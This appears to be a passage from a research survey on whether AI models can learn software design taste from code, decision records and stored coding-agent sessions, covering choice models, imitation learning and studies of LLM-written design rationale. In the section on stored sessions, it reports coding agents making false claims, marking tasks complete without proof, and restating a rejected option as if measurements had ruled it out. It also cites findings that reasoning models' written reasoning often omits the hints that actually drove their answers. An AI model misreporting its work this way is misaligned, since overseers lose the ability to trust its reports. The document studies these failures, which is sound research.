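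Tests of AGENTS.md files have given mixed results. Ghimire and Damian summarise one study in which the files reduced agents' running time, and others in which they raised costs with little or no gain in completed tasks. In a further study, the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as not tidying up unrelated code. But Zarzycki notes that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones there. If so, the benefit can't have come from the knowledge in the rules.

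Written decisions can also be used to check whether code still follows them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) selected 980 decision records from 109 of the larger and more active projects in the GitHub collection. They gave a small language model, Marco-o1, each decision with the five most similar pieces of code, and had it classify the decision as followed, not followed, or impossible to judge from code alone. Three other small models reviewed its answers.

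On 305 decisions that people also checked, the four models were right 83% to 91% of the time. The published rates imply that the code followed 179 of these decisions, so a program that always answered "followed" would have scored 59%. They also imply that Marco-o1, the most accurate of the four, recognised only 42 of the 61 decisions that code couldn't settle and gave a verdict without evidence on the other 19. The human reviewers saw the models' explanations while judging, which may have made them more lenient.

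The models' most common mistakes were about infrastructure and deployment choices, such as how many machines to run. These made up 39 of the 92 cases that the researchers analysed as errors, and included decisions about Terraform, the tool in the chess club example.

None of these experiments separates the effect of a reason from the effect of the instruction that comes with it. Researchers could test this by giving one group of agents a rule alone and another group the same rule with its reason, then setting both a task in which the reason no longer applies. In the OkHttp case, an agent that knew about the Android bug should be willing to restore ALPN support once the faulty phones were no longer in use, whereas an agent that knew only the rule would have no grounds to.

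### Recording reasons at the moment of choice

The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term "intent debt" for the problems caused by not writing down goals, constraints and discarded alternatives. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she distinguishes it from technical debt, which is code that is hard to change, and cognitive debt, which is a lack of understanding among the people who work on the code. In *The Missing Stop Sign*, she compares intent debt to a country crossroads without a sign. Local drivers know who has right of way, so the missing sign causes no trouble until a stranger arrives. A coding agent starts each session in the stranger's position, and it can't casually ask colleagues what they know.

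*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes recording reasons in the commit message, using labelled lines for constraints, rejected options, untested cases and warnings to later developers. In the paper's example, a program that renews expired logins, the rejected options include letting logins last 24 hours, which would violate security policy, and renewing them on a timer, which could make two operations collide. Since the message is part of the commit, the reasons stay attached to the change they explain.

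Stetsenko argues that agents can solve the old problem of effort, because an agent already has this information when it commits and can write it out with almost no extra work. People would only have to review it, though Stetsenko admits that they might approve poor records without reading them. Lore is still a proposal. Stetsenko outlines a six-month test in which two teams would work on the same project, one with Lore and one with ordinary commit messages, but reports no results.

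Several other systems try to record decisions as people or models make them. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a tool that lists a model's assumptions and their alternatives while the model writes code, including routine choices too small for a decision record. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), the agent asks the programmer design questions and keeps the answers in a record that both can edit. *GADR* (2026) extracts decision records from meeting transcripts, where people may mention reasons that never reach the repository.

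The clearest measurements come from interface design. *CLEARFAIRY* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant for Figma, a program for designing screens. Designers talk aloud as they work. When a designer explains too little, the assistant asks a short question or suggests a reason, which the designer can accept, change or reject. Twelve professionals each worked on web designs both with the assistant and with ordinary thinking aloud. A strong explanation had to refer to such things as the situation, prior knowledge or a comparison with alternatives. With the assistant, 83.2% of decisions had a strong explanation, compared with 13.9% without it.

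The designers accepted 85% of the reasons that the assistant suggested, sometimes after changing them. The suggestions may have been accurate, or designers may readily agree with plausible reasons, so acceptance doesn't show that a reason had guided the choice. In a small follow-up test, a language model predicted what a designer would do next, and professionals preferred the prediction made with access to the recorded decisions in 66.7% of cases. Son and colleagues released 417 decisions with the reasons for them. This dataset is a useful start, but it is tiny compared with public code, and its decisions concern spacing and emphasis on web pages more than the structure of software.

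### Stored sessions of coding agents

Coding agents produce another kind of record automatically. Each session leaves a transcript of the user's requests, the agent's replies, the commands it ran and often its written reasoning. The tool Entire saves these transcripts on a separate branch of the project's repository, and *SWE-chat* (2026) collects them from public projects that use Entire. The collection covers only part of each project's history. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) counted 205 repositories in the collection, with a median of eight sessions each, and found that more than half had no commits written by AI.

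Leith instead published the whole history of a 21,000-line tool that Claude models wrote over several weeks. The history contains 210 commits, 25 sessions and 678 instructions from the user. The instructions include design discussions that repositories usually don't record. In one, the user asks whether to split a 1,502-line file. In another, the user recalls deciding after a long discussion that a naming question was cosmetic, and asks the agent to find the conversation. The history also includes failed attempts that no commit preserves. In 14.3% of the agent's code-writing steps, the tests caught an error before the agent committed the code.

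However, the agent's statements are sometimes false. Leith used language models to split its replies into separate claims and check them against the code and other project files. Claims that reported or verified a fact were accurate 94.3% of the time, but claims that proposed a design fix were accurate only 79.4%. Roughly one reply in four or five contained at least one error. These rates come from one project with one user, so they may differ elsewhere.

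*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) found a related problem in 45 agent sessions. It estimates that for 57.8% of the tasks that agents marked complete after editing code, there was no proof between the edit and the completion mark. *From Experiments to Decisions* (Cheng, 2026) studies agents running long series of experiments and describes how their notes could turn a limited result into a general one. In one case, a coordinating agent correctly noted that an option had been rejected only for lack of novelty, then summarised it as if measurements had ruled it out. A later agent that relied on the summary would avoid the option for a false reason.

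A statement in a design document or postmortem can be accurate without being the reason for a choice. People often explain their own decisions unreliably, and language models can have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The reasoning usually gave other grounds for the answer.

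The content of a model's reasoning can also affect its decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested this in models that decide when to intervene and when to stay silent, by either cutting off the second half of a model's reasoning or replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Decisions were closer to the originals with the first half of the reasoning than with filler, which suggests that the content had a modest influence. The study wasn't about code, and a long design discussion might influence an agent's choice more strongly or less.

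In one respect, agents are easier to study than people, because researchers can repeat a choice with one circumstance changed. If an agent writes that it chose a single web server because of the chess club's budget, researchers can rerun the request with a generous budget. If the agent still chooses one server every time, the budget probably wasn't the reason. Researchers can't run that test on the volunteer, who remembers the decision and how it turned out.

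## What choices can reveal when alternatives and outcomes are missing

With human developers, researchers usually have only the choices already made and must infer design taste from them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. If design taste isn't identifiable from repositories, at least two accounts of it fit the data equally well, and researchers can't find out which is right by collecting more repositories of the same kind.

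### Missing alternatives

Economists usually model a choice by giving each option *a* a number u(*a*), its utility, which stands for how much the chooser values it. The probability of choosing *a* from the choice set S is then

P(*a* | S) = exp(u(*a*)) / Σ exp(u(*b*)), where the sum runs over every option *b* in S.

The option with the highest utility is the most likely choice but not a certain one, which allows for mistakes and for differences between cases. Adding the same amount to every utility does not change how likely each choice is, so choices can reveal only the differences between utilities. For two options, the formula for these probabilities is the one that reward models use to compare a pair of answers.

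Suppose 80 of 100 projects use design A and 20 use design B. If every developer considered both, u(A) − u(B) is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, and developers usually preferred A. But B may be a newer design that only 20 developers had heard of. If all 20 chose it, and the other 80 used A because they knew of no alternative, everyone who could compare the two preferred B. The repositories look the same in both cases, even though the developers' preferences are opposite.

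Many intermediate explanations also fit. If everyone considered A, the share of projects using B equals the share of developers who considered B multiplied by the chance that those developers chose it. Any two values whose product is 20% fit the data.

| Developers who considered B | B's chance of winning when considered | u(B) − u(A) | Preferred design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 | A |
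| 40% | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| 25% | 80% | 1.39 | B |
| 20% | 100% | Unlimited | B |

A million projects with the same 80:20 split would give the same table. Declined pull requests show a few rejected designs, but not designs nobody thought of.

In 1977, the economist Charles Manski proposed a model of choice for cases where researchers can't observe which options people chose from, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recounts. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, by Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), shows how much this missing information can matter. They studied households' choices of car insurance deductibles, the part of each claim that the household pays itself. Some earlier studies of risky choices had reported implausibly strong aversion to risk. Barseghyan and colleagues found that low aversion could explain the data if some households had never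 considered some of the deductibles, and that more than three in four households' choices made sense only on that assumption.

Allowing for unobserved choice sets can also change rankings. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share of a market each of five brands would have if every buyer considered all five. In one market, the usual method put brand K first with 29% and brand O fourth with 17%. The estimates that allowed for unobserved choice sets put O first with 50% and K fourth with 10%.

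If a model wrongly guesses which options a person considered, it can even learn the opposite of what they prefer. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like paying more for fewer peanuts. Likewise, a volunteer who knows only two poor designs will pick the less bad one. If a model assumes that the volunteer turned down several good designs, it will learn that the poor one is better than all of them.

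Freedman and colleagues used small grid worlds to simulate a robot making several kinds of wrong assumption about which options a person had. In the most harmful kind, the person's choice could be the worst option in the set the robot assumed. This reduced reward by an average of 2.06 units, compared with 0.23 for the next most harmful kind. But the median loss was zero for every kind, so assuming the wrong set of options often did no harm.

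### Missing outcomes

Even a complete list of alternatives would show only what developers preferred, but taste depends on how well a choice works. If the record includes results, researchers can estimate how well someone who chose differently would have done. Suppose a hosting company sets up 100 similar websites and randomly assigns each one either one machine, with an 80% chance, or two, with a 20% chance. Of the 80 sites on one machine, 40 have a good year, as do 16 of the 20 sites on two.

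The inverse-propensity estimate of a new chooser's average result is

V(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where n is the number of recorded cases and, in case i, xᵢ is the context, aᵢ the choice and rᵢ the result. The original chooser had probability π₀ of making that choice, which is its propensity, and the new chooser would have had probability π. Dividing by the propensity makes up for options that the original chooser rarely tried. For a chooser that always picks two machines, each of the 16 good results counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, so the estimate is 16 × 5 / 100 = 0.8. For one that always picks a single machine, it is 40 × 1.25 / 100 = 0.5. The company's own mixture scored 0.56.

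*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) lists what the calculation needs for every case: the context, the choice, the result and the propensity, which is the probability of making that choice. A repository reliably contains only the choice and part of the context. Reverts record a few bad results, but good results usually go unrecorded, and developers don't write down how likely they were to choose a different design.

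The propensity must also be above zero for every option the new chooser might pick. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good chooser averages −0.1, and a bad one averages −0.7 and picks untried options 60% of the time. The formula has no records of those options, so it adds zero for them, which is the best possible reward. If they actually earn −1, the bad chooser's estimate is −0.1, the same as the good chooser's, even with unlimited data.

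Rarely tried options cause a milder problem. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) notes that they inflate the variance of such estimates. An option with a propensity of 1% gets a weight of up to 100, so a single website that did well by chance could determine the result.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle untried options: forbidding them, guessing their results from similar cases, and allowing only decision rules that rarely pick them. They found the third particularly effective. But it keeps a system close to existing practice, which is a drawback when a project has no good precedent.

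If nobody records any results, the data don't determine how well a different chooser would do, even for someone who has a correct diagram of what causes what. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) proved this in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*.

### Projects that disappear

Results can also be missing because whole projects are missing. Suppose 100 projects use design X and 100 use design Y, and someone scores from 0 to 10 how well each design served its project. Half of the X projects collapse, score 0 and vanish from the web, while the other half average 8. All the Y projects survive and average 6. Because of survivorship bias, anyone who studies only the surviving projects will find that X beats Y by 8 to 6, although the true averages are 4 for X and 6 for Y.

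A model that copies frequencies would do better here than one that compares the survivors' scores. X accounted for half of the original projects but only a third of those that remain, so the first model would correctly favour Y. Because deletion changed the frequencies, they carry some information about outcomes. However, a share of one third could equally mean that few people chose X and every X project survived.

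Real collections have gaps of this kind. Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, sampled GitHub repositories that had received pull requests from coding agents by July 2025, and tried to download them in August 2026. Of the repositories with no stars, 14.4% were unavailable, compared with 2.7% of those with more than 100. Díaz and colleagues suspect that the missing repositories were disproportionately short-lived experiments, but acknowledge that nobody can check this because the data no longer exist.

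The proportion of repositories that are missing limits how wrong a simple count can be. If half of the surviving unstarred repositories use X, then between 42.8% and 57.2% of all unstarred repositories, including the missing ones, must use it. Success rates are less certain because the missing projects might all be failures, or their owners might just have made them private.

### Missing context

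An imitator can copy an expert's habits exactly and still do badly if the expert saw something missing from the data. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give the example of a system that learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights, which the human drivers also watched. In the paper's simplified version, every variable has two values, and the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the footage shows. The driver always responds correctly and scores 1. An imitator that speeds up exactly as often as the driver but can't see the light is right half the time and scores 0.5.

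In the website example, traffic figures correspond to the tail light. If half of the clubs with similar repositories have heavy traffic, and experts give two machines only to those clubs, an imitator that sees only the repositories will also give two machines to half of the clubs, but it can't tell which ones have heavy traffic.

Missing context doesn't always matter. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved that, given only a diagram of causes, copying an expert is guaranteed to match the expert's results if and only if the recorded information accounts for everything that influences both the choice and the outcome. If a volunteer picked between two equally good hosting companies by their logos, losing that reason does no harm. They also showed that the data can sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone can't guarantee it.

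de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a different failure, in which the learner sees everything the expert saw but relies on the wrong part. Their example is a driving system whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driving very well and is useless on the road.

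Extra information can make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment that compared a system given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The system given the path predicted the recorded driving better, but it covered about half the distance the other did and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Finished repositories could mislead a code model in the same way. Teams that install a load balancer often add a small page it can check to see whether each machine is working. A model might learn that projects with such a page should have a load balancer, and then never suggest one for a new project because the page doesn't exist yet. De Haan and colleagues solved the problem by asking the expert about selected situations or by trying out different policies and scoring them, but neither is possible with stored code.

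More data may not help either. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot control, calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". In one case it describes, part of a controller can match its training examples perfectly by copying its own input, so this shortcut exactly solves the imitation problem. Comparisons between pairs of options have the same problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports causal confusion in reward models for three robot tasks, even after training on large numbers of human preferences.

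A later theoretical paper, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025), separates facts that only the expert saw from disturbances that nobody saw. Its imitator tries to recover the expert's average action given the visible history. If half of the projects that look alike need one machine and half need nine, that average is five, which suits none of them. But the history can narrow the possibilities. For instance, a string of commits that fix crashes under load suggests heavy traffic.

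Shao and colleagues can identify even this average only by assuming that the unseen disturbances add to the expert's action and stop having an effect after a known number of steps. That may suit wind acting on a robot, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a company's budget, which can shape every design decision for years.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested imitators in simulations, including one in which an ant-like robot crossed a maze in wind that also disturbed its compass. Ordinary imitators learned to rely on the compass and almost never reached the goal. Two new methods that ignored misleading readings averaged 90% of the expert's success rate. The researchers had designed the simulations, so they could give these methods a diagram showing which readings were misleading, but nobody has a comparable diagram for software design.

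### The case for learning from choices alone

These results show that a record of choices can mislead, but not that public code usually does. A model can predict choices without being given the reasons for them. For example, it can learn that small club websites run on one machine even if it has no information about budgets. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim also proved that if the learner sees everything that guided the expert, plain copying matches the expert's performance, even without reasons or recorded outcomes. Much of what guides a developer is in the repository, including the programming language, the libraries, the existing structure and often the issue that prompted the change.

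Having many projects also helps, because their circumstances differ. Suppose 20% of projects use design B, and a popular tutorial then introduces it to every developer without changing how good it is. If developers already knew about B and usually preferred A, B's share should stay near 20%. If only 20 in 100 had known about B and all of them chose it, its share among new projects should rise towards 100%. Economists use events like this, which change what people consider but not what they prefer, to separate awareness from preference. The test works only if the tutorial doesn't also persuade readers to like B.

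Researchers can learn something even without such an event. Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each person considered some minimum number of options. If there are five designs and every developer considered at least four, the chosen design must be one of that developer's top two. With a minimum of two, it could be any of the top four, so the choice rules out only the developer's least favorite.

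Conventions also make good design easier to learn from choices alone. When thousands of projects built on the same web framework put their database code in the same place, a model can learn where it belongs without any explanation. Such common practice is evidence of what works. It also helps make the choice a good one, because the next maintainer will look there first.

Some questions can be answered without separating preference from ignorance. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) show that people who never considered an option can be described as having considered it and ranked it last, without changing any of their choices. They prove that the cost of a price rise to consumers is the same under both descriptions, provided the rise doesn't change what people consider. If a cloud company charged more for load balancers, for example, an economist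 with good data on demand could estimate the harm to its customers without knowing which alternatives they had looked at. But whether to recommend a design to a newcomer depends on whether earlier developers had rejected an alternative or never heard of it.

### Copying the average choice and improving on it

A model that reproduces the mixture of choices in its data can't beat the best of the people it copies, because its score is the average of theirs. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for experts who all contribute equally to every kind of case. It also shows that a model can get past this limit at low temperature, where it almost always chooses the most common option instead of choosing each option as often as people did. This works like a majority vote. If each of 101 developers has an independent 60% chance of picking the better design, the majority will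 be right about 98% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models on chess games between players rated no higher than a set limit. At low temperature, models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data.

A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If each developer instead has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 2% of the time. In the 80:20 example, a low-temperature model would always choose A. If A is better, the model's success rate rises from 80% to 100%. If B is better and most developers hadn't heard of it, the rate falls from 20% to zero.

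Developers read the same tutorials and copy the same popular projects, so they often make the same mistakes. The conventions that make their choices easy to predict thus make a majority vote less reliable. Chess data also includes most of the information that repositories lack. The rules fix which moves are available, the board shows the position, and the training games included their results.

Varied expertise can also help a model improve on the average. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about an invented world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. If non-experts share misconceptions, a model can still outperform every contributor, but only if people write more about the subjects they know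 best. That condition is plausible for a kernel's memory code, which few beginners touch, but less plausible for load balancers, since many people publish their first attempt at setting one up.

Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can combine facts that no single expert knew together, which comes closest to choosing well without a precedent. For example, a chess club running a world championship needs to keep its web hosting cheap and queue visitors during a rush. A model might learn how to do each from a different project.

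Another approach is to give better engineers' choices more weight. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that estimates each person's skill in each situation while learning from their behaviour, without labels for who is skilled. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess, and could outperform the best demonstrator. In the 80:20 record, though, such a method would need some other sign that the 20 developers who chose B had better judgment.

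### Assumptions that would make taste identifiable

To learn what developers prefer, researchers would need to know which options the developers considered, or have something like the neutral tutorial that changes those options. The record would also have to include every circumstance that affects both the choice and its result, and each serious option would have to appear in every kind of circumstance. Routine decisions across many similar projects, such as where to put a new page in an ordinary web application, may come close to meeting these conditions. A company's decision to split its main program into separate services probably doesn't, because it depends on staff, money and plans that stay private.

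Learning taste takes more than identifying what developers prefer, because they can prefer bad designs. Researchers must either have results for a fair sample of projects, including abandoned ones, or assume that developers choose well often enough, and make independent enough mistakes, for the more common choice to be the better one. Nobody can test that assumption from choices alone, since an 80:20 split looks the same whether the 80% are right or wrong. A follow-up study could test it by picking projects at random when they start and asking their owners a few years later how the design worked out, whether or not the repository still exists.

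## Experiments in recovering unrecorded reasons

When developers leave no reason for a change, a language model might be able to work one out, as programmers do when they read unfamiliar code. The most direct test so far is *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026), by Karan, Dhar and colleagues. They took issues that other researchers had labelled for design decisions and linked them to commits. From these they picked 30 decisions that developers had described clearly in 60 to 100 words and carried out in a single commit. All 30 come from Cassandra, Hadoop and Tajo, three open-source systems for handling large amounts of data.

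Karan and colleagues gave four models (Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3) only the commit message and the changed lines, and asked them to write out the decision. They compared the results with the developers' own descriptions using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. Every model scored above 0.81, and Gemini scored highest, at 0.828.

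One of the researchers also read Gemini's outputs and found that many described what had changed but not why. For a change to the way Cassandra logs incoming data, the output listed recycling old log files, reserving disk space in advance and writing to disk by a different method, but omitted that all three were meant to make the log faster. About two thirds of the outputs were between two and ten times as long as the developers' descriptions.

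Karan and colleagues then added worked examples to the prompt, taken from similar earlier commits. About half of the longest outputs shrank to roughly the right length, and Gemini's score rose to 0.847. The reasons were still missing, but the examples contained only decisions, so examples that include reasons might work better.

The paper concludes that the problem lies in the commits and will probably persist as models improve. That conclusion seems right for reasons that depend on facts outside the code, but too pessimistic for the Cassandra change. Reserving disk space and recycling files are standard ways to speed up writing, so an experienced programmer could guess the purpose from the code. Gemini may also have seen the original issues in training, since the projects are public, which makes the omission more surprising. Asking Gemini separately for the reason would show whether it couldn't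 infer the reason or just didn't write it down.

### How a similarity score hides a missing reason

One of the 30 decisions, YARN-5889, concerns the part of Hadoop that shares a cluster of computers among its users. Each computer regularly sends a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still working. Hadoop originally calculated how much of the cluster each user could have while it handled these messages. The developers moved the calculation elsewhere because of a problem with a lock in the heartbeat code. A lock held by one part of a program makes other parts wait if they need the same data. Gemini's version listed the pieces of code involved, such as "UsersManager", but did not mention the lock.

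BERTScore barely penalises this. It turns every token in both texts into a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. Each token then gets the similarity of its closest match in the other text. With r₁, …, rₘ for the tokens of the developers' text and c₁, …, cₙ for the model's, the two averages are

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ) and P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ),

and the final score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

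Suppose a developer's description has 80 tokens, 16 of which explain the lock. If a model's description covers everything with an average similarity of 0.85, R is 0.85. If it leaves out the lock, those 16 tokens are still matched to loosely related ones, with a similarity of perhaps 0.75, and R falls only to 0.83. A false reason, such as saving memory, might lower R even less, because it would use similar vocabulary. In Karan and colleagues' results, the best and worst models without examples differed by only 0.015.

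Models can also score highly with very little information. *Context Matters* (Gupta et al., 2026) tested four models on writing architecture decision records for 750 repositories. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a BERTScore of 0.820 when given only a record's title, close to the newer Gemini's score with a full commit. The two studies used different texts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a BERTScore of 0.82 is weak evidence that a model has understood a decision.

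The title of a decision record often states the decision. The paper's example is titled "Use Jest as the Testing Framework", and it lists speed, good tools and support for a related language as reasons for choosing Jest, a program for testing JavaScript code. A model could write similar reasons from general knowledge, whatever the team's actual reasons were.

Gupta and colleagues also varied how many of a project's earlier records the models could read:

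| Earlier records given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | BERTScore | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 1,123 |
| The first three | 0.840 | 637 |
| The latest three | 0.844 | 680 |
| All | 0.842 | 710 |

Given a project's latest three records, a model small enough to run on a local computer scored 0.831, more than Gemini scored without any. Gupta and colleagues infer that context matters more than model size, and that recent decisions are the most relevant to the next one. However, a project's first three records helped almost as much as its latest three, so most of the improvement probably came from seeing the project's usual format and vocabulary. They acknowledge that their scores measure how closely a model reproduces the original record, which may itself be poor. The developers' records averaged 527 tokens, but some just link to a wiki page, and a model that wrote a full explanation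 in place of one of those would lose marks.

### Searching the discussion around a commit

Models do much better when they can read what people wrote about a change. Sun and colleagues audited 63 Java commits by hand, then built Argus, a tool that collects the issues, pull requests, reviews and code comments linked to a commit. The language model o4-mini labels the sentences that state a goal, a need or a rejected alternative, and summarises them.

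Sun and colleagues tested Argus on 50 of the commits, using their own annotations as the correct answers. Argus found 164 of the 176 labels the annotators had assigned, a recall of 93.2%. It also assigned 155 labels that they had not, so its precision was only 51.4%.

| Kind of reason | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Missed labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 105 | 32 | 5 | 76.6% | 95.5% |
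| Need | 51 | 79 | 5 | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Alternatives | 8 | 44 | 2 | 15.4% | 80.0% |

Sun and colleagues favoured recall because the summariser can't use a sentence that the first step missed, while a person can ignore an unneeded one. That makes sense for a tool whose users check its output, but it would be risky for building a training set, particularly for the rejected alternatives that repositories most lack. Argus described rejected alternatives for nine commits where the annotators had found none.

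Some errors would teach the wrong preference. In a Spring Boot issue, a developer wrote that "another option" was to keep the existing behaviour and add a note to the documentation. Argus labelled this as a rejected alternative, but the developers chose it. In an OkHttp issue about crashes, Argus labelled a suggested workaround as an alternative, although the app already contained it, according to the next sentence.

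Newer models weren't necessarily better. With the prompt written for o4-mini, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 42.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 29.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may read unstated reasons into sentences that only give context or describe the implementation. But rewriting the prompt for GPT-5.2 raised its precision to 52.4%, so the original prompt caused much of its deficit.

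Twelve Java programmers then judged the summaries of 18 commits. In 29 of 35 ratings they agreed that a summary helped them understand why the change was made, and in 30 that it could save effort, though nobody measured how much time they saved. They saw only the commit message, the code change and the summary, so they couldn't check a reason against the original discussion. One programmer noticed a summary that didn't match its commit, and three wanted to know where the reasons came from. Argus could show this, because it already tracks the source of each sentence.

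### Plausible, good and actual reasons

The programmers could judge whether a reason was plausible, meaning that it could explain the change they saw. A good reason must also be true in the particular case and favour the chosen design over the alternatives. The actual reason is the one that led the developer to make the change, even if it is a poor one.

A plausible reason for the chess club's second machine is that the site will stay up if one machine fails. If the crashes came from too many visitors at once, a good reason is that two machines can share the load. The volunteer may actually have chosen this set-up because it was familiar from a day job.

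To learn taste, a model mainly needs good reasons, because these can guide the next decision. But the strength of a choice as evidence depends on the actual reason for it. If the volunteer compared several designs under heavy traffic, the choice is evidence of what suits such sites. If the volunteer chose the design because it was familiar, the choice is much weaker evidence, and a convincing account of shared load would make it look stronger than it is.

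In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues tried to measure how well models' reasons match those people gave, and whether the models' other reasons are sound. They collected 100 architecture problems from GitHub and Stack Overflow, each with a decision and an expert's arguments for or against it. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the problem and the decision and asked for the arguments. All the discussions were more recent than the models' training data.

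The researchers counted how many of the models' arguments matched the expert's. They labelled the others "helpful" if they were correct and supported the decision, "uncertain" if nobody could tell, or "misleading" if they were wrong.

| Method | Arguments per decision | Precision | Recall | Helpful but unmatched | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.6 | 27.8% | 62.7% | 64.5% | 3.2% |
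| Step-by-step request | 5.8 | 23.7% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 2.3% |
| Five cooperating agents | 5.3 | 26.7% | 71.5% | 67.6% | 1.6% |

Experts gave only about two arguments per decision, so low precision was almost inevitable: if a model gave five arguments, at most two could match. Part of the high recall may come from arguments that suit almost any design. For one app, Llama 3 praised a design for being easy to test and reuse, which the researchers counted as a useful addition to the expert's answer. Programmers say the same about many competing designs. Comparing each model's arguments with the expert's arguments for a different decision, and counting the matches, would show how much of the recall comes from such general arguments.

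In the study, GPT-3.5 also produced a plausible but false reason, that running parts of a program as separate processes would use the computer more efficiently. This left out the overhead of passing data between the processes, which appeared in the response to the step-by-step request because that request included a question about disadvantages.

In another case, a team had chosen Debian, a version of Linux. The experts mentioned its general advantages, but also the time developers would lose adapting code from other versions. Zhou and colleagues found that the models usually didn't give such arguments from experience. A model's argument can therefore be helpful in general but leave out the drawback that mattered to the team.

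### Remembering the reasons behind a well-known system

A model may also have read about a famous project during training. In *Do Large Language Models Contain Software Architectural Knowledge?*, Soliman and Keim (2025) had 14 software engineers ask GPT-3.5 236 questions about HDFS, Hadoop's system for storing files across many computers. The engineers had first worked out the correct answers from HDFS's design documents, issues and code.

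GPT-3.5 had 34.5% precision and 62.0% recall on questions about the reasons for decisions, compared with 50.8% precision on questions about the system's parts and how they connect. Among the questions about reasons, it did worst on rejected alternatives. For example, an engineer asked what other ways the HDFS developers had considered for a component to find the services it needed. According to the documents, they had discussed a shared database of settings and a fixed configuration file. GPT-3.5 instead suggested a service registry and DNS, which are both sensible options.

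The engineers rated the answers about reasons 2.7 out of 5 on average for trustworthiness. They cited a lack of evidence as one problem with about half of the answers they rated poorly.

Comparing several models may not expose such errors. In *LLMs for Software Architecture Knowledge*, Soliman, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) put 229 of these questions to seven other models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek R1. Most again had low precision and higher recall. Some pairs, such as GPT-4o and its smaller version, were more alike in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A vote among such models could make a shared guess look like a well-supported reason. The researchers suggest combining models that make different mistakes.

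These models are now old, and current ones may have memorized more about HDFS. But having memorized a famous system's documents would not help with a small project whose developers never wrote any.

The studies' scoring methods detect different things:

| Scoring method | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| BERTScore (Karan and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues) | The text covers a similar subject in similar words |
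| Reading the outputs (Karan and colleagues) | The text contains some reason |
| Matching annotated sentences (Sun and colleagues) | Somebody stated the reason in the project's records |
| Programmers' ratings (Sun and colleagues) and engineers' trust ratings (Soliman and Keim) | The reason is plausible |
| Matching experts' arguments (Zhou and colleagues) | A person gave the same reason for the decision |
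| "Helpful" and "misleading" labels (Zhou and colleagues) | The researchers considered the reason good |
| Matching design documents (Soliman and Keim; Soliman and colleagues) | The project documented the reason |

None of these methods can establish the actual reason. The best evidence is what developers said at the time, but even that can be unreliable. A model that matched every document perfectly would recover only what developers were willing and able to write.

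### Training on invented reasons

A reason can be useful for training even if it isn't the actual one. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a finished text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A reader of a research paper, for example, works out the missing steps and learns more than the words alone teach. The researchers wanted a model to learn in the same way.

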